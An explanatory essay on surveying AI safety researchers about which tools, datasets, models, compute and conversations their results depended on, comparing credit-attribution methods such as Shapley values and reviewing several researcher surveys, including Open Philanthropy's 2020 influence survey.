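# Surveying researchers about which inputs enabled their AI safety work

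## What it means to ask researchers what their results depended on

A survey of research inputs asks researchers what their results depended on. An input is anything a result drew on, such as a tool, a dataset, a model, a paper, a theory, computing power or a conversation. In AI safety, the field that works on preventing harm from AI systems, such a survey is most useful to funders, who can spend the same money on either a project that addresses a problem directly or a tool that many projects will share. The funder can read the result of a direct project, but a tool's value, if it has any, appears only in results that other people publish. The funder therefore has to learn about it from those people or infer it from evidence such as citations and downloads.

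Much of the money goes to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably act as people intend. Some of this work is mathematical or philosophical and needs little beyond earlier writing and someone to debate ideas with. Much of the rest consists of experiments on language models, which require a model to study, software to inspect it, test questions, and time on expensive processors. Funders already pay for both kinds of work. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners offered up to £1 million through *The Alignment Project*. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals, *A Call for AI Safety Research*, set aside roughly $40 million for anything from credits for using a company's model to founding new research organisations.

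TransformerLens, a free software library, is a typical shared tool. It is used in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a trained model's parameters which algorithms the model has learned. According to its documentation, *Transformer Lens*, the library loads an openly available language model and exposes its activations, the numbers the model computes internally. A researcher can save, change or delete these numbers and see how the output changes. In 2025 the project asked donors on Manifund, a website for funding requests, for $30,000, of which $10,000 would pay for two months of work by its maintainer, Bryce Meyer. The resulting version came out in April 2026 and, according to *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026), works with 48 model architectures and 9,000 models. The findings about alignment are in papers that used the library, not in the library itself. TransformerLens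 lists such papers, including one by Nora Belrose and colleagues on reading off a model's predictions before it has finished computing them.

A library like this is infrastructure, meaning an input built for many projects to share. Benchmarks and open models are infrastructure too. Larson, who took over as maintainer, also planned an ongoing survey of the library's users. Such a survey is a good way to learn what annoys them, but it will tend to miss people who chose a different tool, and we can't tell from feedback about a library alone how much any particular paper depended on it.

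### One paper and five questions

In an invented paper, a researcher investigates why a language model so often agrees with users who are wrong. She runs the model on 3,000 questions in which the user states a false belief, and finds a pattern of activations that appears shortly before the model agrees. When she deletes the pattern, the model agrees half as often.

The researcher's work depended on six inputs. She used an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download, and a software library that let her read and edit the model's activations. Another group had written the dataset of questions. She picked the topic because of a theoretical forum post from years earlier, which argued that systems trained on human approval would learn to please people instead of informing them. She rented 400 hours of computing time. After she had spent a month looking in the wrong place,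 a colleague suggested over lunch that she look at the point between the end of the user's message and the start of the model's reply.

A survey could put at least five questions to her about these inputs. The table gives answers that she might honestly offer.

| Input | What did you use? | What influenced your choices? | What could you not have done without? | What would have replaced it? | What share of the credit, out of 100? |
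|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | Yes | Slightly | An open model, yes; this one, no | A rival open model, after two days of changes | 20 |
| Software library | Yes | Yes, she ran the analyses it made easy | No | Her own code, after three weeks | 15 |
| Dataset | Yes | Yes, it fixed what counted as giving in | Probably | A smaller dataset and a weaker result | 20 |
| Theoretical post | No | Yes, the whole topic | Hard to say | A later post with the same idea, or another topic | 10 |
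| Computing time | Yes | No | Yes | Another supplier at the same price | 5 |
| Colleague's suggestion | Perhaps | Yes | Perhaps | Another month of searching, or nothing | 30 |

An input's credit is the importance a respondent assigns to it, whether as a mention, a rating or a share of a total. Credit may not match how much the result depended on the input, and the five questions produce errors in different places.

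If a survey asks a researcher what she used, someone can check her answer against code and invoices. But the question covers her computing time and not her research position, without which she might have written a different paper. It also treats all uses alike, so a library she ran every day for a year counts the same as one she opened once.

If asked what influenced her choices, the researcher would name the post and the lunch but not the computing time, which she would have rented anyway. Influence is a looser term than dependence, though. The library steered her towards certain analyses because they took one line of code. They may or may not have been the best analyses for her purpose, and a funder who reads "influential" as "helpful" would be assuming that they were.

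Which inputs she says she could not have done without depends on how specifically the survey describes them. She needed an open-weight model, because companies that sell access to their models over the internet do not normally let customers edit the activations, but she did not need the particular one she used. She could therefore accurately answer yes if the questionnaire listed "open models" and no if it named that model. She would also have reached the same result three weeks later without the library, and the question does not specify how much delay would make the library count as necessary.

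Asking a researcher what would have replaced an input comes closest to the question a funder has to decide, because her answer shows how much difference the input made. Without it, she might have spent three more weeks on the work, got a weaker result or abandoned the topic. But to answer, she has to imagine a project that never took place. If the input was code, she can estimate the extra time fairly well if she has written similar code before. If it was a theoretical post she read, she can do little more than guess.

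Asking a researcher for shares of a total forces her to rank the inputs, and it produces numbers that a funder can add up over many papers. Of the five kinds of answer, these numbers have the least certain meaning, even though they look the most informative.

### Dividing credit between inputs that both had to be there

Suppose, for simplicity, that the model and the dataset were both indispensable and that nothing else mattered. Removing either one would have prevented the result, so each could be given 100% of the credit, for a total of 200%.

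Philosophers of science know this problem from arguments about nature and nurture. Northcott (2005), in *Comparing apples with oranges*, quotes an illustration from the biologist Richard Lewontin. If two men lay bricks, one can compare their contributions by counting bricks, but if one mixes mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. Northcott thinks the problem can remain even when the causes share a unit, though Lewontin's readers have usually blamed the lack of one. In Northcott's example, a large and a small bolt of lightning strike a pool of chemicals together and set off a reaction that neither could have started alone. The energy of both bolts can be measured on the same scale, yet the larger one deserves no more credit, because the reaction either happens or does not. Credit can differ only where at least one of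 the causes could have produced some part of the effect by itself. The size or expense of an input therefore does not settle its share of the credit, and computing time that an experiment could not do without would deserve the same credit whether the experiment needed 400 hours or 40.

Northcott does allow a comparison between a cause and a worse version of itself. Speech needs both a brain and vocal cords, so it makes no sense to ask which matters more. But a hoarse throat reduces speech a little and a major stroke may reduce it enormously, and we can compare those two losses. This is a good argument for the replacement question. "How much worse would the paper have been with the next-best dataset, and how much worse with the next-best model?" has an answer, even if the author knows it only roughly, whereas "Was the dataset more important than the model?" may not.

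A funder who still wants shares that add up to 100% needs a rule, and the best-known rule comes from game theory. The Shapley value imagines that the inputs arrive one at a time, notes how much each adds on arrival, and averages over every possible order. In the notation of MathWorld's *Shapley Value*, if *v*(*S*) is the value that a set of inputs *S* can produce and there are *n* inputs in the full set *N*, the share of input *i* is

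$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is what *i* adds to the inputs already present, and the fraction is the probability that exactly those inputs came before it. If the model and the dataset are both indispensable, whichever comes first adds nothing and the other adds the entire result. Each comes first in one of the two possible orders, so each averages one half. By the same reasoning, six indispensable inputs would each get one sixth.

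The equal split follows from the rule's requirement that inputs which play the same part get the same share, not from evidence about the research. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same convention in epidemiology, for workers who both smoked and breathed asbestos. Of these workers, 4.51% got lung cancer, compared with 0.95% of those who only smoked, 0.67% of those exposed only to asbestos and 0.12% of those with neither exposure. If neither exposure ever protects anyone, and the groups are otherwise comparable, these rates imply that smoking was necessary for about 85% of the cancers in the doubly exposed group and asbestos for about 79%, a total of 164%. Luo and colleagues bring the total back to 100% by deciding beforehand that wherever both exposures played an active part, each gets half the responsibility.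 Smoking then gets 51.77%, asbestos 45.57%, and background causes the remaining 2.66%. They point out that the same logic applies to credit as well as blame.

That calculation needs four measured rates. For the invented paper, these would be the success rates of similar projects with and without the model and with and without the dataset, and nobody has those figures. When the paper's author writes "20" beside the dataset, she relies on intuition for both the rule and the data. Another respondent with the same history but a different rule could write "50" without making a mistake.

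Awkwardly, Shapley shares depend on how the survey groups the inputs, even when everyone accepts the rule. Suppose the author needed one model and one library, so that each gets a half. If the questionnaire separately lists a second software package that the library relies on, there are three indispensable inputs with a third each, and software's total rises from a half to two thirds although nothing about the paper has changed. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) shows the same effect in an invented case where a charity sends vaccination reminders and a state government provides the vaccines. The charity's share was 250,000 vaccinations when the government was treated as a single body, and about 45,000 when it was treated as ten necessary agencies.

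Substitutes raise a different difficulty. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently. If either had never lived, the other would still have invented it, so each contributed nothing if contribution is measured by what the world would have lost without him. Sempere regards this as a defect of the test and prefers the Shapley value, which gives each man half the credit. In the hypothetical paper, where one model was indispensable and either of two libraries would have served equally well, the Shapley value gives the model two thirds of the credit and each library one sixth. This is better than giving no credit to the library she used, but it gives the same credit to the library she didn't use.

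The larger question for a funder is whether shares of past credit should affect what to pay for next. Sempere argues that they should, using an example of two donors who have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project worth 15 units of benefit, or separately fund two projects worth 10 each. If each donor counts the full 15, both choose the joint project, producing 15 units instead of 20. If each counts only 7.5, both choose the separate projects. But the argument works only while both donors are still deciding. Once one has paid into the joint project, the other's $1,000 adds 15 units there and only 10 elsewhere, so a donor who relied on the 7.5 figure would choose the worse option. Funders of research tools are often in the second donor's position. The open-weight model already exists and will stay free whatever they do, so they need to know what a better library would add given the model,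 which a share of the credit for last year's paper does not measure.

### Why ask the authors at all

The alternative to asking researchers is to read the traces their papers leave, especially reference lists, which are known to be incomplete. MacRoberts and MacRoberts (2010), in *Problems of citation analysis*, studied the content of articles in biogeography, the study of where species live, and found that the articles did not cite most of the work that had influenced them. Authors consistently cited some types of influential article and left out others, and they made extensive use of work that is rarely cited. The invented paper would probably cite the model and the dataset, and it might cite the library. It could easily omit the forum post, and the lunch would not appear in a reference list. The case for a survey is that the paper's author knows about all of these inputs.

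The case against relying on her answer is that she may not know what her results depended on, may not remember, or may not say. She never saw the project run without the library, and in experiments people often misjudge what helped them. She may have forgotten the post, which came at the start of a project that may have taken eighteen months. She might also credit only the most recent input. Luo and colleagues describe a similar habit in online advertising, where companies commonly give all the credit for a sale to the last advertisement the customer clicked, even if an earlier one had made the customer more likely to buy. And she may have reasons to give too much credit to her colleague, or to a tool her employer makes.

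Recall bias, salience and stake can each distort researchers' answers. Recall bias is systematic rather than random error in what people remember. If authors regularly forget what happened early in a project, theoretical posts will get too little credit, however many authors the survey reaches. Salience is how easily something comes to mind, regardless of its importance. A lunch conversation that ended a month of frustration is easier to recall than a software library that never broke. Stake is a respondent's personal, professional or financial interest in how people rate an input. An author has a stake in the library's rating if she wrote part of it or hopes the funder will pay for its upkeep.

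## Surveys of alignment researchers about the tools they use and want

In 2026 Fabian Degen, a master's student at Oxford who had helped build version 3.0 of TransformerLens, asked AI safety researchers which open-source tools they wished existed. He kept the form to about five minutes so that busy people would answer it. He first asked about their research area, experience and workplace, then about the tools they lacked. As prompts, he suggested code they keep having to rewrite, a feature missing from a tool they already use, and an experiment they can't run because nobody has written the software for it.

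He meant the answers mainly for newcomers, who could build something useful while looking for a job or a mentor, though he thought they might also help allocate funds. The form was due to close on 1 September 2026, after which he planned to publish a list of wanted projects, broken down by field and seniority. He does not appear to have published any results by early December.

The prompt about rewritten code probably gives a funder the best evidence, because it is about work respondents have already done. Someone who has written the same function for five projects knows roughly how much work they would have saved by having it already. To answer the other two prompts, people have to imagine what they would do with something they have never had. Degen also gave TransformerLens as an example of the kind of tool he was looking for, which may have steered people towards software libraries.

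The closest precedent is a survey that Jacques Thibodeau, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, the pseudonymous Janus and Logan Riggs released in March 2022. They were a team at AI Safety Camp, a programme for collaborative research projects, and planned to build tools based on language models, such as a program that would condense existing alignment research or expand an outline into a draft post. They received 22 responses, some of them incomplete. To save time, they used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to extract the key points from the open-ended answers. They listed the common themes in rough order of frequency but didn't report how many people raised each one. Readers would need the original spreadsheet for those counts, which the team offered on request.

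Respondents complained that coding up new ideas was slow, that they could not find their own old notes, and that turning an intuition into mathematics was hard. One thought the biggest obstacle was not knowing whether an idea was any good. The team then described hypothetical tools and asked respondents to assume they worked. Many strongly agreed that it would be helpful to have an AI version of their favourite alignment researcher give feedback on their drafts. They were less keen on a copy of the field's main online forum with posts and comments written by GPT. Because respondents assumed the tools worked, their enthusiasm is closer to an upper limit on demand than to a forecast of it.

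One survey respondent spent less than 2% of their time discussing ideas but valued it more than anything else they did. Another spent perhaps 5% of their time talking to knowledgeable people and called it very important. The team concluded that discussion took little time but seemed very valuable. The evidence that it took little time is mixed, because their summary also lists discussion with colleagues among the activities that filled most of respondents' time. The respondent at 2% also mentioned lacking a network, so that answer was partly a wish for more conversation. Even so, the hours spent on an input are a bad measure of its importance. In the invented paper about models that agree with users who are wrong, a single conversation over lunch may have saved the researcher another month of searching.

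Other organisers have asked about needs more broadly. In 2023 Justen, Base and Li of the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed AI safety experts for the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of leaders in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. They invited 54 people at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Redwood Research, and 19 answered. Among other things, they asked what infrastructure AI safety needs, by which they meant anything that builds up the field. Respondents suggested a journal, conferences, courses, a media campaign and office space. They also wanted more capacity to test and audit models, which is closer to the shared tools and benchmarks that a research funder might mean by infrastructure.

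Justen and colleagues compare this part of the results to a brainstorm, because respondents didn't rate each other's suggestions. They also warn that people filled in the survey quickly, and that the sample represents the experts that experienced staff at their organisation know.

MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for new AI safety researchers, held 23 interviews in late 2025 with hiring managers, research leads and funders. It concluded that safety organisations are short of senior researchers who can supervise junior ones.

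The organisers of these surveys tended to ask about things they could supply. A contributor to a software library asked about software, and a team planning language-model tools asked about those tools. This is a sensible way to plan one's own work, but a funder can't choose between a library and a mentoring programme by comparing the surveys, because no respondent compared the two.

### Why wishes are a poor guide to past dependence

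When researchers list the tools they need, they leave out the ones that already work well. If someone had asked the researcher who wrote the invented paper what she needed in the week after she finished it, she might have named a faster way to search through activations, but not an open-weight model or a library for editing activations, because she already had both. A funder who treated her list as a ranking of value would give the model and the library zero, although she could not have done the work without the model and the library had saved her three weeks. If the library's maintainer then lost funding and the code stopped working with new models, the library might be at the top of next year's list.

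Researchers do mention open-source tools when they are asked about their current work instead. *How open source machine learning software shapes AI* reports that all two dozen machine learning practitioners interviewed called these tools a crucial part of their workflow. This corrects the omission, but it doesn't help a funder choose between tools, because everyone gave the same answer.

What respondents ask for also depends on what they know exists. In early 2021 AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field, asked a wide range of interested people what would help them. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* includes a comment from one of the people behind that survey, who recalled that a substantial fraction of respondents had wanted help that already existed, but could no longer remember the figure and guessed between 20% and 70%. About half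 of the respondents probably came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Established researchers may know more about what is available. Where respondents do want something that already exists, the funder should pay to publicise it rather than duplicate it.

People may also correctly report a shortage without identifying its cause. *Alignment researchers, how useful is extra compute for you?* introduced a form to measure demand for a shared computing cluster. A commenter replied that Google was already giving researchers large amounts of free time on its AI chips, much of which went unused. According to the commenter, many people could not pay the accompanying cloud charges of less than $500 a month, even to unlock chip time worth more than $50,000. These people would truthfully have said in a survey that they needed more computing power, although a small grant would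 have solved the problem. The post's author largely accepted the point and thought that paying those charges might make the cluster less urgent. The author does not seem to have published any results from the form.

The inputs researchers want can also be the ones they have depended on. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed AI researchers in general about talent, data and computing power. Respondents most often named talent, both as a factor in their projects' success and as a priority for extra money. According to an AIhub interview about the survey, the question about success concerned respondents' most significant projects, so it was close to asking which inputs deserved credit. The two answers can match when an input is both essential and scarce, as skilled people usually are. But "talent" is a very broad category, and I would expect the answers to match much less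 often if respondents had to choose between named libraries or datasets.

### Model access and computing power

Surveys of what researchers use avoid some of these problems. The most careful one in AI safety, *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023), examines access to models. It combined a count of what published papers had used with interviews about what researchers lacked. Bucknall and Trager collected 66 safety papers, starting from the publications of five AI organisations and adding papers that cited them. For each paper, they recorded how the researchers had accessed and used the model.

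Of the 37 papers from AI companies, 26 studied models that the researchers or their employer had built, compared with only one of the 18 academic papers. Ten of the academic papers used openly available models, and five used an API, which lets a program send requests to a company's model. None of the 25 interpretability papers relied on an API alone. The overall shares depend on where the search for papers began, so they don't describe AI safety research as a whole.

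A count like this leaves out abandoned projects, because they produce no papers. Bucknall and Trager used 12 interviews to learn about those. Seven interviewees, all mainly academics, described access as a major factor in which projects they pursued. One had tried using a model's feedback to improve other models, with mediocre results on InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. The researcher's team returned to the idea when ChatGPT became available through the API. This account is close to what a funder needs, because it includes an input, a project and what happened without the input. But the interviews were about access in general, and interviewees gave such accounts only when they thought to.

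Bucknall and Trager also describe an author who tried to explain a model's behaviour assuming that the company had trained it with human feedback, and learned after publication that it had not. Better information about the model would have improved the paper, but the author would have been unlikely to ask for it in a survey beforehand, because they didn't know the assumption was wrong.

Outside researchers still complain about their access to models. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers said they had only days to study a model before its release, when they used to have weeks. Researchers often share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. These accounts come from reporters' interviews, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

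The most detailed recent evidence on interpretability tools comes from a trial in Germany, reported in *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025). The trial let researchers inspect and alter models running on a computing cluster at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences. The team selected 16 of 29 applicants, from seven European countries, and ran the trial from 12 May to 25 June 2025. Participants used NNsight, a software package with some of the same uses as TransformerLens. They rated the system 4.2 out of 5 for onboarding and ease of use, and all wanted to keep their access.

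About half of the users estimated that the system had saved them 10–30% of their time, another third estimated 30–50%, and one person estimated more than 50%. Asking about time saved is useful because it partly answers the replacement question. However, Heithoff and colleagues had built the system that participants were rating, and few participants gave feedback. The percentages would be consistent with only six respondents, split three, two and one. Participants often preferred NNsight to TransformerLens because it could run experiments remotely, but the organisers had chosen people who needed a lot of computing power and would naturally value that feature.

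Participants in the trial asked for larger models, but they mostly used GPT-2 and a model with 8 billion parameters, and only occasionally used the 70-billion-parameter model already available. The small version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters and runs on an ordinary laptop. Participants may have wanted to learn the system on something simple, or they may have found the larger model too unreliable, since models spread over several processors sometimes crashed. Either way, six weeks of use gave little sign that their work depended on large models.

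Northeastern University's *Participant Information Sheet for Exempt Research* (2025) invited researchers to join a related study through 15- to 30-minute interviews about their experiences and "pain points" with mechanistic interpretability. Searches turned up no published results yet. One of the investigators, Emma Bortz, is on the team behind the American platform on which the German system is based. She and her colleagues therefore have good reason to want honest complaints, but also a stake in how interviewees rate such platforms.

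Outside alignment, *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 229 first authors about the computing power used for 312 papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. Respondents gave the number of graphics processors for 288 of the papers, but only 172 of the papers included a number. Among the 140 papers for which the two figures could be compared, the author reported more processors than the paper in 46.4% of cases, fewer in 15.0%, and the same number in 38.6%.

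Some respondents explained that they had run experiments that they left out of the paper. Authors can therefore supply information about inputs that is missing from their papers, although the comparison can't show which figure was right when an author and a paper disagreed. The survey measured how much computing power each project used, but that amount does not settle how much credit the computing power deserved, as Northcott's lightning example showed.

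### Whether anyone has asked about credit

No published survey appears to have asked alignment researchers which inputs enabled specific results. The table lists the closest surveys and interview studies of people in AI safety, all with published findings.

| Study | Who answered | What it measured | What the organisers had built or offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and colleagues, 2022 | 22 respondents | Use of time, value of activities, wishes | Planned language-model tools for alignment research |
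| Justen and colleagues, 2023 | 19 of 54 invited experts | Wishes for the field | Events and support for the effective altruism community |
| Bucknall and Trager, 2023 | 12 interviewees, plus a count of 66 papers | Use in papers, obstacles and wishes in interviews | No tool, but they recommended special APIs for research |
| Heithoff and colleagues, 2025 | Some of 16 trial users | Use, satisfaction, estimated time saved, wishes | The system under test |
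| MATS Research, 2025 | 23 interviewees | Shortages in organisations | A research fellowship with mentors |

Finding enough respondents does not seem to be the main obstacle to surveying alignment researchers about their tools. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 of them for *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, but asked about demographics, personality and views on the field. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked 53 experts which research should come first, but because it was anonymous, no one could check whether they favoured their own areas.

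Some relevant data may also be unpublished. In a comment on the analysis of the AI Safety Support survey, an organiser of the Alignment Jam research events mentioned a survey of "pain points" that included in-person sessions with several leading safety researchers, and offered to share the anonymised results privately. Judging by its name, that survey was also about what researchers lacked. Open Philanthropy has asked people working on AI risk what influenced their careers, which is much closer to a question about credit but doesn't cover what made a particular result possible.

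## A funder's surveys of what influenced people working on AI risk

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, ran surveys in 2020 and 2023 of people who worked, or seemed likely to work, on risks from AI and other possible global catastrophes. It funds many of the courses, conferences and student groups that bring people into this work, and it wanted to know which of these programs had made a difference.

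The questions were about careers. Someone who credits a student group with bringing them into AI safety is in a sense crediting it with every paper they have written since, but they probably wouldn't mention the software library behind one of those papers. The rankings therefore don't show which tools or datasets to fund. Answers about careers are also harder to check than answers about a paper, which can be compared with its reference list and often its published code, and the events may have happened ten years earlier. The comparison of methods does carry over to research inputs. In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked the same people much the same question in four ways and got different answers.

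### Who answered in 2020

Eli Rose, who wrote up the 2020 survey, and Claire Zabel, who led the grantmaking it was to inform, collected answers between September and November. They invited 242 people and 217 answered, or about 90%, compared with about a third of the experts invited to take the Meta Coordination Forum survey. They had told people to expect two hours, but later guessed that the survey took closer to three. Each respondent could take $200 or have it sent to a charity. The payment probably raised the response rate, and it probably also helped that the invitation came from a major funder of the respondents' field or from an adviser they knew.

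Few people refused, so non-response can't have distorted the results much. How respondents were selected is a bigger worry. Advisers in fields such as technical AI safety and biosecurity recommended people they expected to do a great deal of good in their careers. As a guide, the organisers told each adviser to think of people so valuable that the adviser would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation rather than see one of those people shut out of the field. Some advisers worked for organisations that respondents later rated. People tend to know those who have been through their own programmes, so this could have raised those organisations' scores even if every respondent answered honestly.

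Only some of the respondents to the *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) were technical AI researchers. Others worked in AI policy, community-building or research on which global problems should come first. Most held the longtermist view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. They were highly educated (39% had a doctorate or were studying for one) and far more involved in effective altruism than respondents to a general survey of that movement.

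The organisers wanted recent influences, so they looked for people whose promise had become apparent since mid-2017. But respondents had on average first heard of the relevant ideas in 2015, and Rose thinks most of the influences they reported date from 2015 to 2018. Newcomers take a few years to become known to an adviser. A survey about published papers would have a shorter delay, since the organisers could pick the papers by date.

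Rose also warns that nearly all the data are success stories. Someone who attended a workshop, disliked it and took a job in banking would not have received an invitation to the survey. Surveys of authors miss abandoned projects in the same way.

### Four ways of counting the answers

Respondents first wrote a short account of how they came to their work. They then brainstormed everything that had increased the good they expected to do beyond what they would expect of siblings or classmates with similar abilities and circumstances. Going to university, for example, didn't count if most of those classmates had gone too. Respondents considered their teenage years, their life since then and the people who had mattered to them, then picked the four most important factors.

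The comparison with classmates kept people from listing things that everyone has, such as university. Anyone surveying research inputs would have to be careful about using this kind of comparison. If authors compared their project with similar ones, they would leave out an open-weight model that all the projects used, and a funder of infrastructure wants to hear about such shared inputs.

The 217 respondents produced 867 listings. Because they could write anything, the listings ranged from a conversation with a named person to an altruistic temperament. About 62% of the listings fitted none of the categories the organisers tracked in detail. For the rest, someone at Open Philanthropy had to decide what each answer referred to. A listing of two books counted as half a listing for each. If a respondent credited career coaching from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on using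 their careers to do good, the organisation and the coach each got half.

Next, respondents saw a table of 34 influences connected to effective altruism, including organisations, books and discussion groups, and rated how much each had helped or hindered them. They then chose the three that had helped most. Altogether, the survey measured influence in four ways.

| Measure | Did respondents see a list? | What counted |
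|---|---|---|
| Top factors | No | Share of all listings when each respondent chose four |
| Mentions | No | Share of respondents who named the influence anywhere in their written answers about factors |
| Impact points | Yes, of 34 influences | Ratings of help and hindrance, turned into numbers and added up |
| Top influences | Yes, the same 34 | Share of all listings when each respondent chose three |

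According to the instructions, respondents would also be asked whether something else could have taken a factor's place. None of the four measures uses those answers, so an influence that merely came before an equally good substitute scores as highly as one that nothing could have replaced.

"Slightly helped" was worth 1 impact point, "helped" 3 and "helped a lot" 10, and the matching grades of hindrance were worth −1, −3 and −10. A respondent could use each of the two extreme grades at most three times. If a respondent ticked two grades for one influence, the influence got the average of the two, so "slightly hindered" together with "helped" came to (−1 + 3)/2 = 1.

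Open Philanthropy then calculated each score twice, once counting all respondents equally and once giving each a weight for the good it expected their career to do. Two people with a weight of 50 together counted as much as one person with a weight of 100. One adviser assigned provisional weights to all 217 from their career histories and plans, other advisers proposed changes where they disagreed, and the organisers averaged the results. If *r*<sub>ij</sub> is the number of points that respondent *i* gives influence *j*, and *w*<sub>i</sub> is that respondent's weight, the influence's share of the points is

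$$P_j=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,r_{ij}}{\sum_k\sum_i w_i\,r_{ik}}.$$

The numerator is the sum of the weighted points for one influence, and the denominator is the sum for all influences. Setting every weight to 1 gives the unweighted share. In the made-up example below, three people rate three influences.

| Respondent | Weight | Student group | Research institute | Book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | Helped a lot (10) | No significant interaction (0) | Slightly helped (1) |
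| Ben | 20 | Helped (3) | Slightly hindered (−1) | Helped (3) |
| Chen | 100 | Slightly hindered and helped (1) | Helped a lot (10) | Slightly helped (1) |
| Unweighted points | | 14 (50%) | 9 (32%) | 5 (18%) |
| Weighted points | | 260 (18%) | 980 (70%) | 170 (12%) |

The student group gets half the points without weights, but with weights the institute gets 70%, and Chen alone supplies 1,200 of the 1,410 points. The ranking also depends on the scale. If "helped a lot" were worth 5 instead of 10, the unweighted totals would be 9 for the group, 4 for the institute and 5 for the book, so the book would overtake the institute even though the answers were the same.

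Chen's dominance is exaggerated but not absurd, since most of the real weights were below 100 and a few were much larger. The organisers stress that the weights were guesses. They reran the analysis without the roughly 30% of respondents with the lowest weights, whom they knew least about, and the main results hardly changed. This is only mildly reassuring, because those respondents had little effect on the weighted totals anyway. Dropping the few respondents with the highest weights would have been a harder test.

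A funder could weight papers in the same way, so that an input behind an important result counts for more than one behind a minor result. This makes sense if the funder can judge the papers. But the ranking of tools would then partly reflect the funder's taste in research, and readers who don't share that taste would have reason to see the unweighted ranking too.

### What changed when respondents saw a list

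Open Philanthropy itself ranked 1st or 2nd on the two prompted measures, for which respondents saw the list, and 13th or 15th on the two unprompted measures, for which they answered from memory. Local effective altruism groups, including student groups, ranked higher on the unprompted measures. In the weighted results, they were 1st, or tied for 1st with 80,000 Hours, on those measures and 4th or 7th on the prompted ones.

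Some of this could happen without anyone making a mistake. A respondent whose top four factors were her mother, her curiosity, a maths teacher and a friend could also put Open Philanthropy among the top three of 34 listed influences without contradicting herself, because none of her four was on the list. But this can't fully explain the results, because Open Philanthropy also did badly in the count of mentions, which had no limit of four.

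There is also more direct evidence of inconsistency. The organisers looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about 20% had named an organisation, a work or a discussion group among their top four factors, but later passed it over for something outside those four. For example, someone might list a student group but not a certain book among their top four, which implies that the group mattered more to them. If they later include the book but not the group in their top three from the list, that implies the book mattered more. One of those answers must be wrong, unless the respondent understood the two questions differently.

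The organisers were more suspicious of the prompted answers because a prompt, like a leading question, can suggest an answer. Someone asked how much a named organisation helped them may instead answer an easier question, such as whether they like it. But a list can also remind people of real help they had forgotten. It does this only for the things it includes, though answers from memory are also selective if some kinds of help are harder to recall than others. Laboratory experiments give some reason to doubt people's accounts of what influenced them, with or without a list.

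At least some respondents could say that an influence had helped them even though they disliked it. Alongside each rating of help, respondents were asked how they felt about the influence, and they reported negative feelings more often than negative effects. Influences associated with the rationalist community, a movement devoted to clearer thinking that overlaps with effective altruism, drew more negative reactions than others, even when their net effect was strongly positive. Liking an influence could still have raised its rating slightly, for example from "slightly helped" to "helped".

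It is especially plausible that a list reminds people of a funder's influence, because they remember the conference that changed their plans more readily than the foundation that paid for it. If the list prompts them to credit the foundation too, the credit is accurate, but the same help may be counted twice. Open Philanthropy didn't know how much respondents had done this, and it suggested mostly ignoring its own rank. Research inputs overlap in a similar way. An author may credit a software library, the package it depends on and the grant that paid its maintainer, but is likely to mention only the library without a prompt.

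The organisers could not decide which measure was best and recommended giving each about the same weight. This is reasonable, but an average of two prompted and two unprompted measures still contains about half of any error that prompting causes. The gap between the measures may be more useful than their average. An influence that scores well on all four, as 80,000 Hours did, is more likely to have mattered than one that scores well only when respondents are shown a list.

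Unprompted answers have a weakness too, because they are spread across many different items. Three organisations placed third, fourth and fifth on the unweighted count of top factors, although fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents listed each one. A few different answers could have changed that order. Ratings suffer less from this because everyone considers every item. A reader commenting on Rose's introduction pointed out that ten ratings from each of 200 people make 2,000 data points, and that comparisons within the same person can allow for some people rating more generously than others. Rose and Zabel had not tested any differences for statistical significance.

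A list can also leave out whole categories. Among the 34 listed influences, organisations received 60–70% of the credit, books and other writing 20–30%, and discussion groups and forums 10–20%. The list had no rows for individual people. When Rose added direct contact with specific people, using the top factors measure, it received about 30% of the credit and organisations' share fell to roughly 40%. A questionnaire about research inputs that listed only software, datasets and models would similarly miss informal conversations with colleagues.

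In their written answers, respondents named no major influence connected with effective altruism that the organisers had left off the list. The closest was the blog *Wait But Why*, which mattered to only a few respondents. This suggests that well-informed organisers can draw up a good list, though respondents all knew who was asking and may have had effective altruism in mind from the first question.

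Before the survey, the organisers thought it plausible that a few efforts had mattered more than 100 times as much as the rest. The best-scoring influences got about 40 times as many impact points as the worst, and none got more than 10% of the total. Rose concluded that impact was spread more evenly than expected, but the scoring method made that result more likely. A respondent could give a book that had turned their life around at most ten times as many points as one that had slightly helped, and on the other measures every mention or listing counted the same. If a few research inputs matter enormously, a survey scored this way would understate how much.

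### Employees, founders and the funder

OpenAI ranked much higher in the weighted results than in the unweighted ones. Its employees tended to have high weights and to say that their employer had increased the good they expected to do. That may well have been true if they did that good through their jobs, but the survey was mainly about how people had come to be where they were, and a current job is an odd answer to that. The organisers thought some of the credit might belong to particular colleagues or small teams rather than the company. The timing may also have mattered, because the survey took place before a group of staff left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. Some of them might have rated OpenAI differently a year later, even though its past influence on them would not have changed.

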